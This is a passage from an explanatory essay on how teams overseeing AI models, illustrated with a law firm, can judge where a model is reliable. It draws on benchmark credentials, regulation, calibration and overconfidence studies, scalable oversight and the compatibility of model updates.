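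Developers also decide which results to publish, so a clean record can mislead even if every figure is true. A model with a 1% error rate has about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without an error. If a developer ran this test on 20 versions with that error rate, the chance of at least one clean result would be about 63%. Readers who saw only that result would think the model was better than it is. They can't correct for this unless they know how many tests the developer ran.

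Outside testers have less reason to pick flattering results, and they can keep their questions secret. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that the industry group MLCommons administers its AILuminate benchmark privately and keeps spare prompts to rotate in. It also quotes Google DeepMind researchers describing a way to test their models in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Keeping one biosecurity benchmark confidential took just over a minute of computation. Secrecy makes memorised answers much less likely, but the questions may still be unlike an overseer's work.

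Some proposals go further and would have outsiders audit the developers. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, announced an institute, AVERI, to promote such audits and set standards for them (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026). According to its framework, which defines four levels of assurance, credible audits require deep access to the developer. These audits would mainly help people judge whether a company manages the dangers of its models responsibly. A favourable audit would give the lawyers a reason to trust the developer's reports, but it wouldn't show how well the model reads German leases.

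Auditors can make mistakes as well. They often check a benchmark by altering its questions slightly and seeing whether the scores change when they shouldn't. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, identify five ways such checks fail, and argue that details of how auditors carry them out can produce the conclusion without anyone noticing. An overseer therefore needs to know how the validation was done to judge a certificate marked only "independently validated".

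### Approving the product or retraining the person

Regulators of medicine and aviation have long had to decide what happens to an approval when the approved product changes. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI medical devices plan for changes in advance, as described in its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The plan consists of a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact (Jha, *Understanding the FDA's New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software*). Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new marketing application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). Changes outside the plan can still require one.

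A program that looks for fractures in X-rays might be approved with a plan that lets the manufacturer retrain it on images from new scanners, provided that it still finds at least 95% of the fractures in a fixed set of test images. A retrained version that finds 96% could be released even if it had become better at wrists and worse at ribs. The approval would still be valid, but a radiologist who had learned to trust the program on ribs would now be wrong. Setting a minimum for each kind of fracture would limit how much worse the program could get at any one kind, but it wouldn't tell the radiologist what had changed.

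Aviation authorities approve aircraft and also regulate what pilots must learn when an aircraft changes. A pilot who is qualified on one variant and moves to another must complete differences training, which covers only what differs between the two. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has five levels of this training, ranging from reading about the differences alone to practising in a full flight simulator or the aircraft itself. Under European rules, a pilot who hasn't flown the variant within two years of the training must train again or pass a check, with exceptions for some light aircraft.

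This system depends on someone identifying the differences that matter. Pilots of the previous Boeing 737 could qualify to fly the 737 MAX with a short computer-based course. The course did not mention MCAS, new software that could push the nose down automatically, so pilots held valid credentials for the MAX without having been taught about it. After MCAS contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, the FAA required simulator training before pilots could fly the aircraft again.

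An oversight team needs both what the FDA's plans provide, which is help ensuring that a changed product still meets a minimum standard, and what differences training provides, which is teaching the people who work with the product what has changed. A developer could supply the material for both by listing, with each model update, the tasks on which the new version does better or worse than the old one. The lawyers could read that list in a few minutes, but they would still need to know how the developer looked for differences.

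### What EU law will require

The European Union's AI Act also covers both the product and its overseers, but only for "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's examples include tools for examining visa applications and preparing court rulings. *Article 13* requires providers of these systems to supply instructions that state the intended purpose, the level of accuracy users can expect, how the provider measured it, and any known circumstances that may affect it. They must also cover any changes the provider planned when it first assessed the system, the system's expected lifetime, and the maintenance and software updates it needs.

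This would give overseers much of what a benchmark score leaves out. But Article 13 specifically mentions performance for particular groups of people, "when appropriate", and has no matching provision for particular kinds of task. Providers must describe the system's limitations, so a serious weakness in German documents ought to appear somewhere. Still, a provider might give only one overall accuracy figure and a vague warning about foreign languages.

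The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to supply a system in a way that enables its overseers to understand its relevant capacities and limitations, watch for unexpected performance, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate". The article includes no test of what overseers have understood, so they could receive an excellent manual and still believe that the system is 93% reliable everywhere.

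None of these duties apply yet, because amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that other EU laws already regulate. Even then, a model that summarises leases for a private law firm would probably not count as high-risk.

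Most of the listed uses also won't need a certificate from an outside body. The European Commission's *Article 43* reproduces the text from before the amendments, under which providers of all the listed systems except biometric ones assess their own compliance. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives the example of a change of operating system or software architecture that may affect compliance. As with the FDA's plans, changes the provider specified at the first assessment don't count as substantial, at least for systems that continue to learn in use.

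### What a usable credential states

A credential can help an overseer decide what to check only if it states the version, region, standard, sample size, conditions and expiry. Here is what one might contain for the lawyers' model.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Version | The exact model release, with the firm's own instructions and search tool |
| Region | Summaries of German commercial leases of up to 60 pages, from clean digital files |
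| Standard | Every date, sum and break clause matches the lease, in the judgment of two German-qualified lawyers |
| Sample size | 300 leases from different landlords, with no errors, so an error rate under about 1% |
| Conditions | One attempt per lease, with no human corrections, and all results reported |
| Expiry | The next model update, or six months, whichever comes first |

Each item prevents a particular mistake. Without the region, Shah might apply the result to scanned leases. Without the standard, nobody could tell whether a summary with one wrong date counted as correct. The expiry date allows for changes in the work as well as in the model. For example, a new German law could change what a correct summary must contain.

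Writing down the region may be the hardest part. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, argues that the best models still fall well short of people in parts of many tasks, but that these gaps are harder to describe because they no longer consist of simple errors or made-up facts. A weakness such as "research plans that look sensible but can't be carried out" is much harder to spot in advance than an easily recognised one such as "German leases".

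Such a credential would also take a lot of work. If a lawyer needed 20 minutes to check each summary, 300 leases would take 100 hours, and that would cover only one region and one version of the model. Few outsiders will do that for a small firm, so the team will usually have to run its own probe tasks (tasks with known answers). It can start with far fewer than 300, because showing that the model is weak in a region takes much less evidence than showing that it is strong. If the model gets 30% of German summaries wrong, checking ten would take a little over three hours and have a 97% chance of revealing at least one error.

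## What can a team go by when it cannot check the work itself?

A team can write probe tasks only where it can find out the right answer, and for much of the lawyers' work it can't. If the lawyers ask the model how likely a landlord is to win an appeal, they may wait two years for the court to decide. A question about Japanese tax has an answer today, but none of them could tell whether the model got it right. Experienced lawyers may disagree about whether a negotiating strategy was good, even after the negotiation is over.

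People still form beliefs about a model when they can't check its work. But in Jones and colleagues' experiment, students who got no feedback were about as likely to follow an AI that was always wrong as one that was always right. The lawyers need something else to go by, such as the model's own confidence, help from another AI, or a way to correct for their own mistakes as reviewers.

### What developers believed about their own speed

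Experts can misjudge how AI affects their own work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In the study, 16 programmers completed 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and after the study they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took them 19% longer when they could use AI.

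The programmers had recorded how long each task took, so losing track of time can't fully explain their mistake. But they did each task only once, either with AI or without it, and never saw how long it would have taken the other way. The effect showed up only in a comparison of the two randomly chosen groups of tasks. Experts in machine learning and economics were also wrong, predicting that AI would cut the time by 38% and 39% respectively.

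The trial measured speed, not the correctness of the AI's output. It covered a small group using early-2025 tools on projects they knew very well. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, attributes the misjudgment partly to inexperience with AI. The slowdown is probably out of date. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time by 18% for ten of the original programmers and by 4% for 47 new ones, though neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero. METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the programmers kept some tasks out of the study that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided any task that would take 20 hours by hand but two with AI.

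To try to get around this problem, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers. Their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier misjudgment, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

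METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to a newer AI model, Fable 5, or an older one, Opus 4.6, and gave them all the same task of making a model-training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This design prevents people from choosing tasks that suit the AI, but it only compares the two models with each other, so it can't show how much either one helps.

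Kwa tried to avoid self-reports by starting from the amount of code merged. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, then under a standard economic model their total output would be multiplied by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5. But someone still has to judge how useful the code is, because AI may use more lines to do the same job and people may ask it for programs that nobody needs.

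People are probably working faster with AI than they did in early 2025. But the trial is still evidence that experts with years of experience in a job can use an AI in it for weeks and be wrong about whether it helps.

### How well a model's confidence comes across

When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option, but users usually see only the answer's text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared the internal probabilities with what people concluded from the text. The 301 participants each saw 40 answers with explanations and estimated how likely each was to be right. Some saw multiple-choice questions on academic subjects and others saw trivia questions. For the trivia, the researchers measured internal confidence by asking the model whether its own answer was true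 and taking the probability it gave to "true".

The *discrimination gap* is the difference between how well people can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones and how well the model's internal confidence separates them. The usual measure of this separation is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

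| Model and questions | AUC of internal confidence | AUC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The *calibration gap* concerns the size of the estimates, not their order. The models' internal confidence was closer to their true accuracy than people's estimates were, and on the multiple-choice questions people generally overestimated the models' accuracy. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so people used to easier questions may have overestimated more than they would in ordinary use. This choice of questions wouldn't explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

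Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The long explanations from GPT-3.5 had a median of 115 words, and the short ones 34. Across the three models, people's AUC, a measure of how well they told right from wrong answers on which 0.5 is chance, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only an answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". A lawyer who trusts a five-page memo more than a one-paragraph reply may be responding to its length.

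The researchers also had the models write explanations that expressed low, medium or high confidence. When they analysed only the cases where this wording matched the internal probability, both gaps were smaller. But people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, because most of them knew too little about the subjects. When they overrode a model, they were right 33% of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39% of the time. If a model honestly says it isn't sure, Shah can see the need to ask Weber, but is no better able to find the right answer alone.

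### Do current models know when they are right?

Developers of commercial models often keep the internal probabilities hidden, so a team usually has to ask the model for a figure. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, did this with 15 models and 200 private multiple-choice questions. They graded the figures with the Brier score, which is the average of

(p − y)²

where p is the stated probability of being right, and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it isn't. With p at 0.9, a right answer adds 0.01 and a wrong one adds 0.81, so confident mistakes are expensive. Someone who guessed among four options and always stated 25% would score 0.1875 on average.

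The two best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than the guesser. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's newest models, which scored 0.367. A team therefore can't assume that a recent model from a good family will give useful confidence figures.

There are signs that the best models' confidence is becoming a better guide to their accuracy. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that most models tested in June 2026 were overconfident, by as much as 29 percentage points, whereas the average confidence of GPT-5.6 Sol, tested in July, was within 0.1 points of its accuracy. The July models were also better at giving higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. But the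 only task was to judge whether a portrait was real, which is much simpler than the long jobs people now give to agents.

The evidence on agents is less encouraging. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three models attempted 100 difficult software repairs. A second agent built on the same model then reviewed each repair and estimated the chance that it worked.

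| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

A team that knew the actual success rates could correct the first column. For GPT-5.2-Codex, a standard statistical adjustment reduced the average calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. But the adjustment keeps the estimates in the same order, so the AUC stays at 0.58. The corrected agent would have good calibration but hardly any resolution, like the overseer who believes "93% everywhere".

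The estimates were slightly more informative when the agents made them before seeing any repair, with AUCs of 0.62, 0.53 and 0.64. The differences are small enough to be chance, but all three favor the earlier estimates. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking repair distracts the reviewer from how hard the problem is. In one case, an agent estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because it was unclear how to find a setting the repair needed. The agent that saw the finished repair estimated 82%, and the repair failed.

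A model's confidence before it does the work also measures something different from its confidence afterwards. *CALIBER* (2026) separates the chance that a model can solve a problem from the chance that a particular solution is correct. The lawyers need the first to decide what to give the model and the second to decide what to check. A small agent in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) was much better at estimating the first. Its AUC was 0.88 for telling tasks it usually completed from tasks it usually failed, but only 0.65 for telling good from bad attempts at the same task.

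Some models learn more from failure than others. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models nine coding jobs in sequence, chosen so that each model could do about half of them. Each success earned $1 and each failure cost $1. Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned to turn down more jobs and earned more, while GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many. None of the models became well calibrated. Their choices were reasonable given the chances of success they stated, but those estimates were too high. On longer software tasks, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

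All the agents in these experiments are small or have since been replaced, and the newest models may do better. For now, a team has more reason to use an agent's confidence to decide which kinds of task to delegate than to decide which finished work to accept.

### Asking another AI to check

A reviewer that looks for faults may help more than one that rates its own confidence. Kaddour and colleagues also told the reviewing agents to find bugs before estimating whether a repair would work. Among repairs that failed, the share that reviewers rated at least 70% likely to work fell from 72% to 45%. For one failed one-line repair, an ordinary reviewer estimated an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer noticed that another part of the program would discard the result, and estimated 25%.

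For GPT-5.2-Codex, though, looking for bugs lowered the estimates for good and bad repairs by about the same amount, so the reviewer became more pessimistic but no better at telling them apart. For the other two models, estimates fell more for bad repairs than for good ones, but the samples were too small to rule out chance.

A second opinion from a different model doesn't necessarily solve this, because models can agree and still be wrong. Before the work began, the three models agreed on 87% of tasks about whether a repair would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. After bug-finding reviews, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right in 38% of those cases.

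Human reviewers working with an AI could do better than either alone. Researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for the problem of supervising AI systems on work that people can't judge well unaided. This is hard to study because someone has to know whether the supervision worked. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), from Anthropic, describes using tasks that specialists can do but that neither non-specialists nor the AI can do reliably. Non-specialists work on these tasks with the AI, and the researchers score the results against the specialists' answers, which the participants never see.

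In Anthropic's first experiment, people chatted with an unreliable model while answering academic questions and questions about long texts under a time limit. They did much better with the model than either they or the model did alone. The model was from 2022 and made obvious mistakes. People may find it harder to improve on a model that is right more often and makes more plausible mistakes.

Google DeepMind has used a similar design for checking facts. *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about the project, describes an AI assistant that searches the web and writes a report on whether a model's statements are true. Human raters then judge the statements with or without the report. The assistant checks facts better than the raters but worse than expert fact-checkers, and the project aims to bring the raters up to the experts' level.

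An overall improvement in raters' accuracy can be misleading, because they may still do badly where the assistant is wrong. For example, raters might judge 70% of 1,000 statements correctly on their own. With help from an assistant that is right about 800 of the statements, they might get 90% of those 800 right but only 40% of the other 200. Their overall accuracy would still rise to 80%.

| | Statements | Raters alone | Raters with the assistant |
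|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant right | 800 | 560 right | 720 right |
| Assistant wrong | 200 | 140 right | 80 right |
| All | 1,000 | 700 right | 800 right |

With the assistant's help, the raters improve by ten percentage points. But they do worse than they would have alone on the cases the assistant gets wrong, a sign of over-trust, and they reject some of its correct verdicts, a sign of under-trust. They end up exactly as accurate as the assistant, so the team would have done as well by accepting every verdict without reading it.

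These numbers are invented because the talk gave none. The group was comparing ways of presenting the report to see which led raters to trust it appropriately. The report could include a verdict or leave it out, show all the search results or only the cited evidence, or present arguments for opposing verdicts. Leaving out the verdict makes raters look at the evidence themselves, but they may then miss things the assistant found. A team that tries any of these should separately score the cases where the assistant is wrong, because the average score can rise even as raters stop catching the assistant's mistakes.

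### Correcting for the reviewers' own mistakes

Even with help, reviewers will sometimes approve bad work because they are wrong about what the model did. A reviewer who sees only part of what it did will rate what they believe it did. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose modelling those beliefs so that developers can interpret the reviewers' feedback correctly. They focus mainly on training, where a model learns what people value from the ratings they give.

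A small example shows how such a correction could work. Shah rates two summaries that cite court rulings. The first looks thorough, and Shah thinks there is a 90% chance that its citations are real. The second looks careless, and Shah puts the chance at 50%. Let a be the rating Shah would give a summary with real citations and b the rating for one with invented citations. If Shah rates the summaries 8 and 0, averaging over the two possibilities, then

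0.9a + 0.1b = 8

0.5a + 0.5b = 0

The solution is a = 10 and b = −10. Now suppose a record of the model's searches shows that it invented the citations in the first summary. Training on Shah's raw rating would give the model a reward of 8 for something Shah would have rated −10. Someone who knew Shah's beliefs could correct this, even though Shah never noticed that the citations were invented.

The values of a and b remain ambiguous when Shah's beliefs don't vary enough. If both summaries looked equally thorough, Shah would rate both 8, and the two equations would be the same. They would fit both a = 10, b = −10 and a = 8, b = 8, and the second pair would mean that Shah doesn't mind invented citations. A thousand more ratings of thorough-looking summaries wouldn't show which pair is right. Someone would have to show Shah summaries that prompt different beliefs, or ask Shah directly.

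The correction also depends on knowing what Shah believes, which is hard to establish for one person and harder for thousands of raters. Lang and Forré therefore introduce "belief model covering", a looser requirement that doesn't need a precise model of the evaluator's beliefs. They suggest that the internal representations of a large AI model, suitably adapted, could stand in for those beliefs. They call this proposal preliminary, and it would add another AI whose accuracy somebody has to establish.

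An oversight team can use a much simpler correction that epidemiologists apply to imperfect medical tests. If e is the true error rate, c the share of errors that a reviewer catches, and f the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly flags, then the share of all outputs flagged is q = ce + f(1 − e), and so

e = (q − f) / (c − f)

Suppose Shah flags 16% of 1,000 German summaries. Novak has tested Shah on summaries with known errors and found that Shah catches 60% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct summaries. The true error rate is then (0.16 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05), or 20%. Shah has caught 120 of the 200 errors, so about one in ten of the 840 summaries Shah accepted is wrong.

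The formula has the same weakness as the ratings. If Shah flagged correct and incorrect summaries equally often, c and f would be equal and the flags would contain no information about the error rate. The formula also assumes that the errors in Novak's test were as hard to spot as the model's own. If Shah catches only 30% of the model's errors, the true rate is 44%. The formula gives an error rate for the whole batch but doesn't identify which summaries are wrong.

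### Does a test on easy cases hold for hard ones?

The lawyers wanted these methods because they didn't know where the model was reliable, but now they need to know where each method is reliable, whether it is the model's stated confidence, the AI reviewer or Shah's checking. Stated confidence, for example, was useful for some of Ahuja's financial documents and nearly useless for others.

A team can test a substitute on work where the team knows the answers, then use the substitute where it doesn't. Novak did this with Shah, and Anthropic's design does it with specialists. The team's picture of where the substitute is reliable then comes from real feedback rather than from another substitute. But the test is useful only if its results also hold for the work that nobody can check.

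Measurements of a model's overconfidence may carry over fairly well between similar tasks. *Blind Spots* (2026) compared models' predictions of success with their results on two sets of tasks that involve typing commands into a computer. GLM-5.2's predictions were 13 percentage points too high on the easier set and 15 points too high on the harder one. For the weakest model, the gap grew from 38 to 41 points. A team that had measured a model's overconfidence on the easier set and subtracted it from the model's predictions on the harder set would have removed most of the overconfidence there. In both sets, however, a computer could check whether the task had succeeded.

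A change in working conditions can matter more. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave agents from six companies 41 questions about invented financial documents. The agents answered once with only the relevant documents and once with the full collection, which included irrelevant files. Accuracy fell for all six, by between 4 and 18 percentage points, although the questions and correct answers were the same. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a wrong answer when it was free not to answer in 15% of cases with only the relevant documents and 33% with the full collection. Sánchez, who works for an AI company, found that several of the study's conclusions depended on how the answers were graded, so the exact size of these effects is uncertain. But a law firm that tests its model on only the relevant documents should expect worse results from a client's full archive.

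The hardest inference is from how well a model does work with checkable answers to how well it does open-ended work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that there is a "growing chasm" between AI performance on the two. AI systems have improved quickly at tasks where success is easy to verify, but when Kapoor and colleagues had agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Kapoor and colleagues describe these as first results and plan to repeat the tests with better models. METR (2026) makes a similar distinction in its review of Claude Mythos 5.2, which it considers a substantial improvement over Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks".

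Known answers are easiest to find for verifiable tasks, so a team's tests will tend to cover the tasks where the model is stronger. Training may make this worse. Developers use reinforcement learning to reward models for correct answers to problems that a computer can check, and some of the methods that *CALIBER* describes train confidence on the same kind of problem. *Position* (2026) cites evidence that this general type of training can also make calibration worse. It is unknown whether better-trained confidence carries over to work that is hard to check, such as a negotiating strategy. Kapoor and colleagues compared only AI's performance, not the reliability of its confidence or of AI reviewers. But if performance drops and confidence doesn't, overconfidence will grow.

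What a team can do about this depends on why feedback is missing. The lawyers can write down the model's forecasts for the appeals now and score them when the courts decide. One landlord's victory can't show whether 70% was the right forecast, but 50 decisions would be a fair test if the firm still uses the same model. For Japanese tax, the lawyers can pay a specialist to grade a random sample of answers, then use the grades to test the model's confidence and any AI reviewer.

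To judge negotiating strategies, a team can have several experienced lawyers grade the same ten strategies without seeing one another's grades. If the lawyers mostly agree, their grades can serve as a standard, though an expensive one. If they don't, the team has no standard against which to check the model's confidence or a second AI's approval, and should mark the model's skill at this task as "unknown" in its map.

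## What happens to the map when the model changes?

A team may learn about a model from its own checks, a credential or a specialist's grades, but what it learns is about one version of that model. A model update is any change of version, instructions or tools that may change where the model is reliable, and it can suddenly make an accurate map wrong. The team may end up worse off even if the new version is better overall.

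Suppose the developer updates the model from the 1,000-item example.

| Type | Items | Errors before | Errors after | Reliability before | Reliability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 6 | 6 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| B | 200 | 60 | 6 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| C | 200 | 4 | 40 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| All | 1,000 | 70 | 52 | 0.930 | 0.948 |

The team doesn't know that the errors have moved, so it keeps using its 200 checks on type B. It still catches 90% of the errors it sees there, but that is now only about five errors. About 47 get through, compared with 16 before the update. Checking 200 items at random would let about 43 through, so following the old map is now worse than having no map. Checking type C instead would let 16 through.

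The update looks like a success because the team's checks show that the share of wrong outputs in type B has dropped from 30% to 3%. Overseers who expect an AI's skills to rise and fall together, as Kelly and colleagues' participants did, would conclude that the model had improved at everything. Nobody checks type C, so the team may hear about those 40 errors only from clients.

The old map's error is now 0.2 × 0.27 + 0.2 × 0.18 = 0.09, almost the same as the error of the overseer who believed "93% everywhere" before the update. But that overseer had no reason to prefer type B, so would have spread the checks across the types.

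### Backward compatibility

Software engineers call an update backward compatible if older programs still work with it. Bansal and colleagues applied this idea to people's beliefs about a model. In their example, a doctor has used a 95% accurate AI for a year and learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate overall but makes mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and may now make the wrong decision for some of these patients.

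They call an update locally compatible with a person's map if the new version is right on every input where the old version was right and the person trusted it. A globally compatible update is right wherever the old version was right, so it suits every user. Few real updates manage that, so they also define a score:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right

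In the example, the old version was right on 930 items. If the new version gets 36 of those wrong, all in type C, overall compatibility is 894/930, or 96%. Compatibility is still 100% for types A and B, but only 82% for type C, where 160 of 196 previously correct items are still correct. A team would need the score for each region to see the problem.

The figure of 36 is also the lowest possible. It holds only if the items the old version got wrong in type C are still wrong and the six errors in type A are the same six as before. A region's error rate can stay the same even when the model gets different items wrong.

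The harm an update causes depends on the map as well as the model. If the team had already been checking type C, it would have caught most of the 36 new errors.

Bansal and colleagues tested this with their assembly-line game. At round 75 of 150, the accuracy of Marvin, the AI adviser, rose from 80% to 85%. For some players the update was compatible. Marvin might go from being wrong about all blue squares to being wrong about only small ones. For others it was incompatible, and Marvin started making mistakes on objects it used to get right. Compatible updates raised players' scores, while incompatible ones lowered them below those of players who had kept the less accurate Marvin.

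A single mistake is enough for this to happen. Players gained 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 for accepting wrong advice, so a player with a perfect map would average 3.2 cents per object with the old Marvin and 3.4 with the new one. Over the remaining 75 rounds, the improvement was worth about 15 cents, which is less than the loss from accepting one piece of wrong advice.

A player who never revises the old map keeps rejecting good advice about large blue squares after a compatible update and still averages 3.2 cents. After an incompatible update in which all the errors fall on objects the player trusts, the average is 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents. The old map makes the player too cautious in the first case and too trusting in the second, which is far more expensive at these stakes.

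Players did adapt, and their scores levelled off again before the end. But the game showed them the result of every decision, and few overseers get that feedback.

To make updates more compatible, Bansal and colleagues changed how developers train the new version. Training normally reduces a loss L, which measures how wrong the model is. They added a penalty for new errors:

L_c = L + λ·D

Here D equals L on cases the old version got right and zero on all others. When λ is 1, a mistake on a case the old version got right counts twice as much as any other mistake. A higher λ puts more weight on compatibility.

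They tried this on classifiers that predict whether a convict will reoffend, a hospital patient will die or a borrower will fail to repay. For each task, they trained old versions on 200 examples and new ones on 5,000. Without the penalty, the new versions performed better but were often incompatible with the old ones. One got wrong 60% of the cases its predecessor had got right, and the other five got wrong between 24% and 47% of such cases. A model trained on only 200 examples probably gets many cases right by luck, so updates to established products may do less damage.

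With the penalty, compatibility at first rose with little loss of performance, but raising it further reduced performance more. Training the new version to imitate the old one's probabilities worked less well, because the old version was less accurate and its confidence was less well calibrated. A developer can therefore often avoid some new errors with little loss of performance, but avoiding all of them could mean giving up much of the improvement.

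### The same problem in language models

Researchers have applied this idea to language models, usually under another name. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls a case that changes from right to wrong a "negative flip". It defines the negative flip rate as the share of all cases that flip this way, which is 3.6% in the example. Some later papers divide by only the cases the old version got right, which gives 3.9%, or 100% minus the compatibility score.

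In *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023) reduced negative flips in classifiers by blending the weights of the old and new versions. The blended model kept the new version's improvement in accuracy and took no more computation to run. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) worked on language models adapted for tasks such as summarising conversations. They cite Bansal and colleagues' argument that updates can disrupt a user's picture of what a model can do.

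The method trains a small add-on for the new model. When the model being trained predicts the next piece of text correctly, the training pulls it towards the new version, and otherwise towards the old one. This cut negative flips by up to 40%, for instance when updating Llama 1 to Llama 2. A 40% cut would still leave about 22 of the 36 new errors in the example.

Echterhoff and colleagues also argue that a change from one wrong answer to another can do harm. If the lawyers' model always swapped the day and month in German dates, Shah could learn to swap them back. If an update made the model get the dates wrong in some other way, Shah's correction would be useless, although the model's accuracy hadn't changed.

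Only someone who trains the model can use these methods. Most overseers have to take the version they get, so it matters how much language models change in practice. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) gave 2,000 multiple-choice questions in physics, law, psychology and economics to two versions each of Llama and Qwen, two families of downloadable models. Each version answered every question ten times, which helped separate real changes from chance variation.

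Qwen's accuracy rose from 44.9% to 47.7%. It did better on 306 questions and worse on 254, by more than the margin Cacioli allowed for chance on any one question. But Cacioli found that randomly relabelling which answers came from which version could also produce 254 declines, so the count doesn't show that Qwen really got worse on that many questions. In law, Qwen got worse on more questions than it improved on, although it gained in the other three subjects, so a team that used it for law might have done better with the old version. Llama also gained overall but got worse in physics, and its 270 declines were more than relabelling would usually produce.

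Some of this movement needs no special explanation, since a model that always gets a question right can only get worse at it. Cacioli points out that this wouldn't explain why one model family got worse at law and the other at physics. But two pairs of models and four subjects are not much to generalise from, and these models are far smaller than the best current ones.

An update can also break tasks that the old version did confidently. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, examined six updates to small language models. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen 2.5 correctly chose the blue whale, while its successor Qwen 3 chose the howler monkey. On general multiple-choice questions, answers that turned wrong tended to be ones the old version had been unsure about. On one set of programming problems, though, the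 old version's confidence hardly helped predict which programs would turn wrong. Across the five updates between models of similar ability, its AUC for identifying those programs ranged from 0.44 to 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. Each update had only 10 to 17 such programs, so these figures are rough.

The new version's confidence did better on the multiple-choice questions, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.85, but only when Sheng and Lu limited the test to questions the old version had got right, and overseers rarely know which those are. Across all questions, the AUCs were only 0.59 to 0.63. Other signals, such as how differently the two versions rated the same text, worked better for some tasks and updates than for others.

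Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old version. In one test, this repaired 29% of the newly wrong programs and raised accuracy by 1.8 percentage points. In two others, it repaired some answers but produced no clear overall gain, because the old version also failed on some requests the new one would have got right. They chose the signals after seeing the results, so a team shouldn't expect to do as well.

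### When a team replaces a person

Human teams face a similar problem when a colleague leaves. If a tax specialist replaced Weber at the law firm, Shah and Novak might keep sending German rulings to the new person out of habit.

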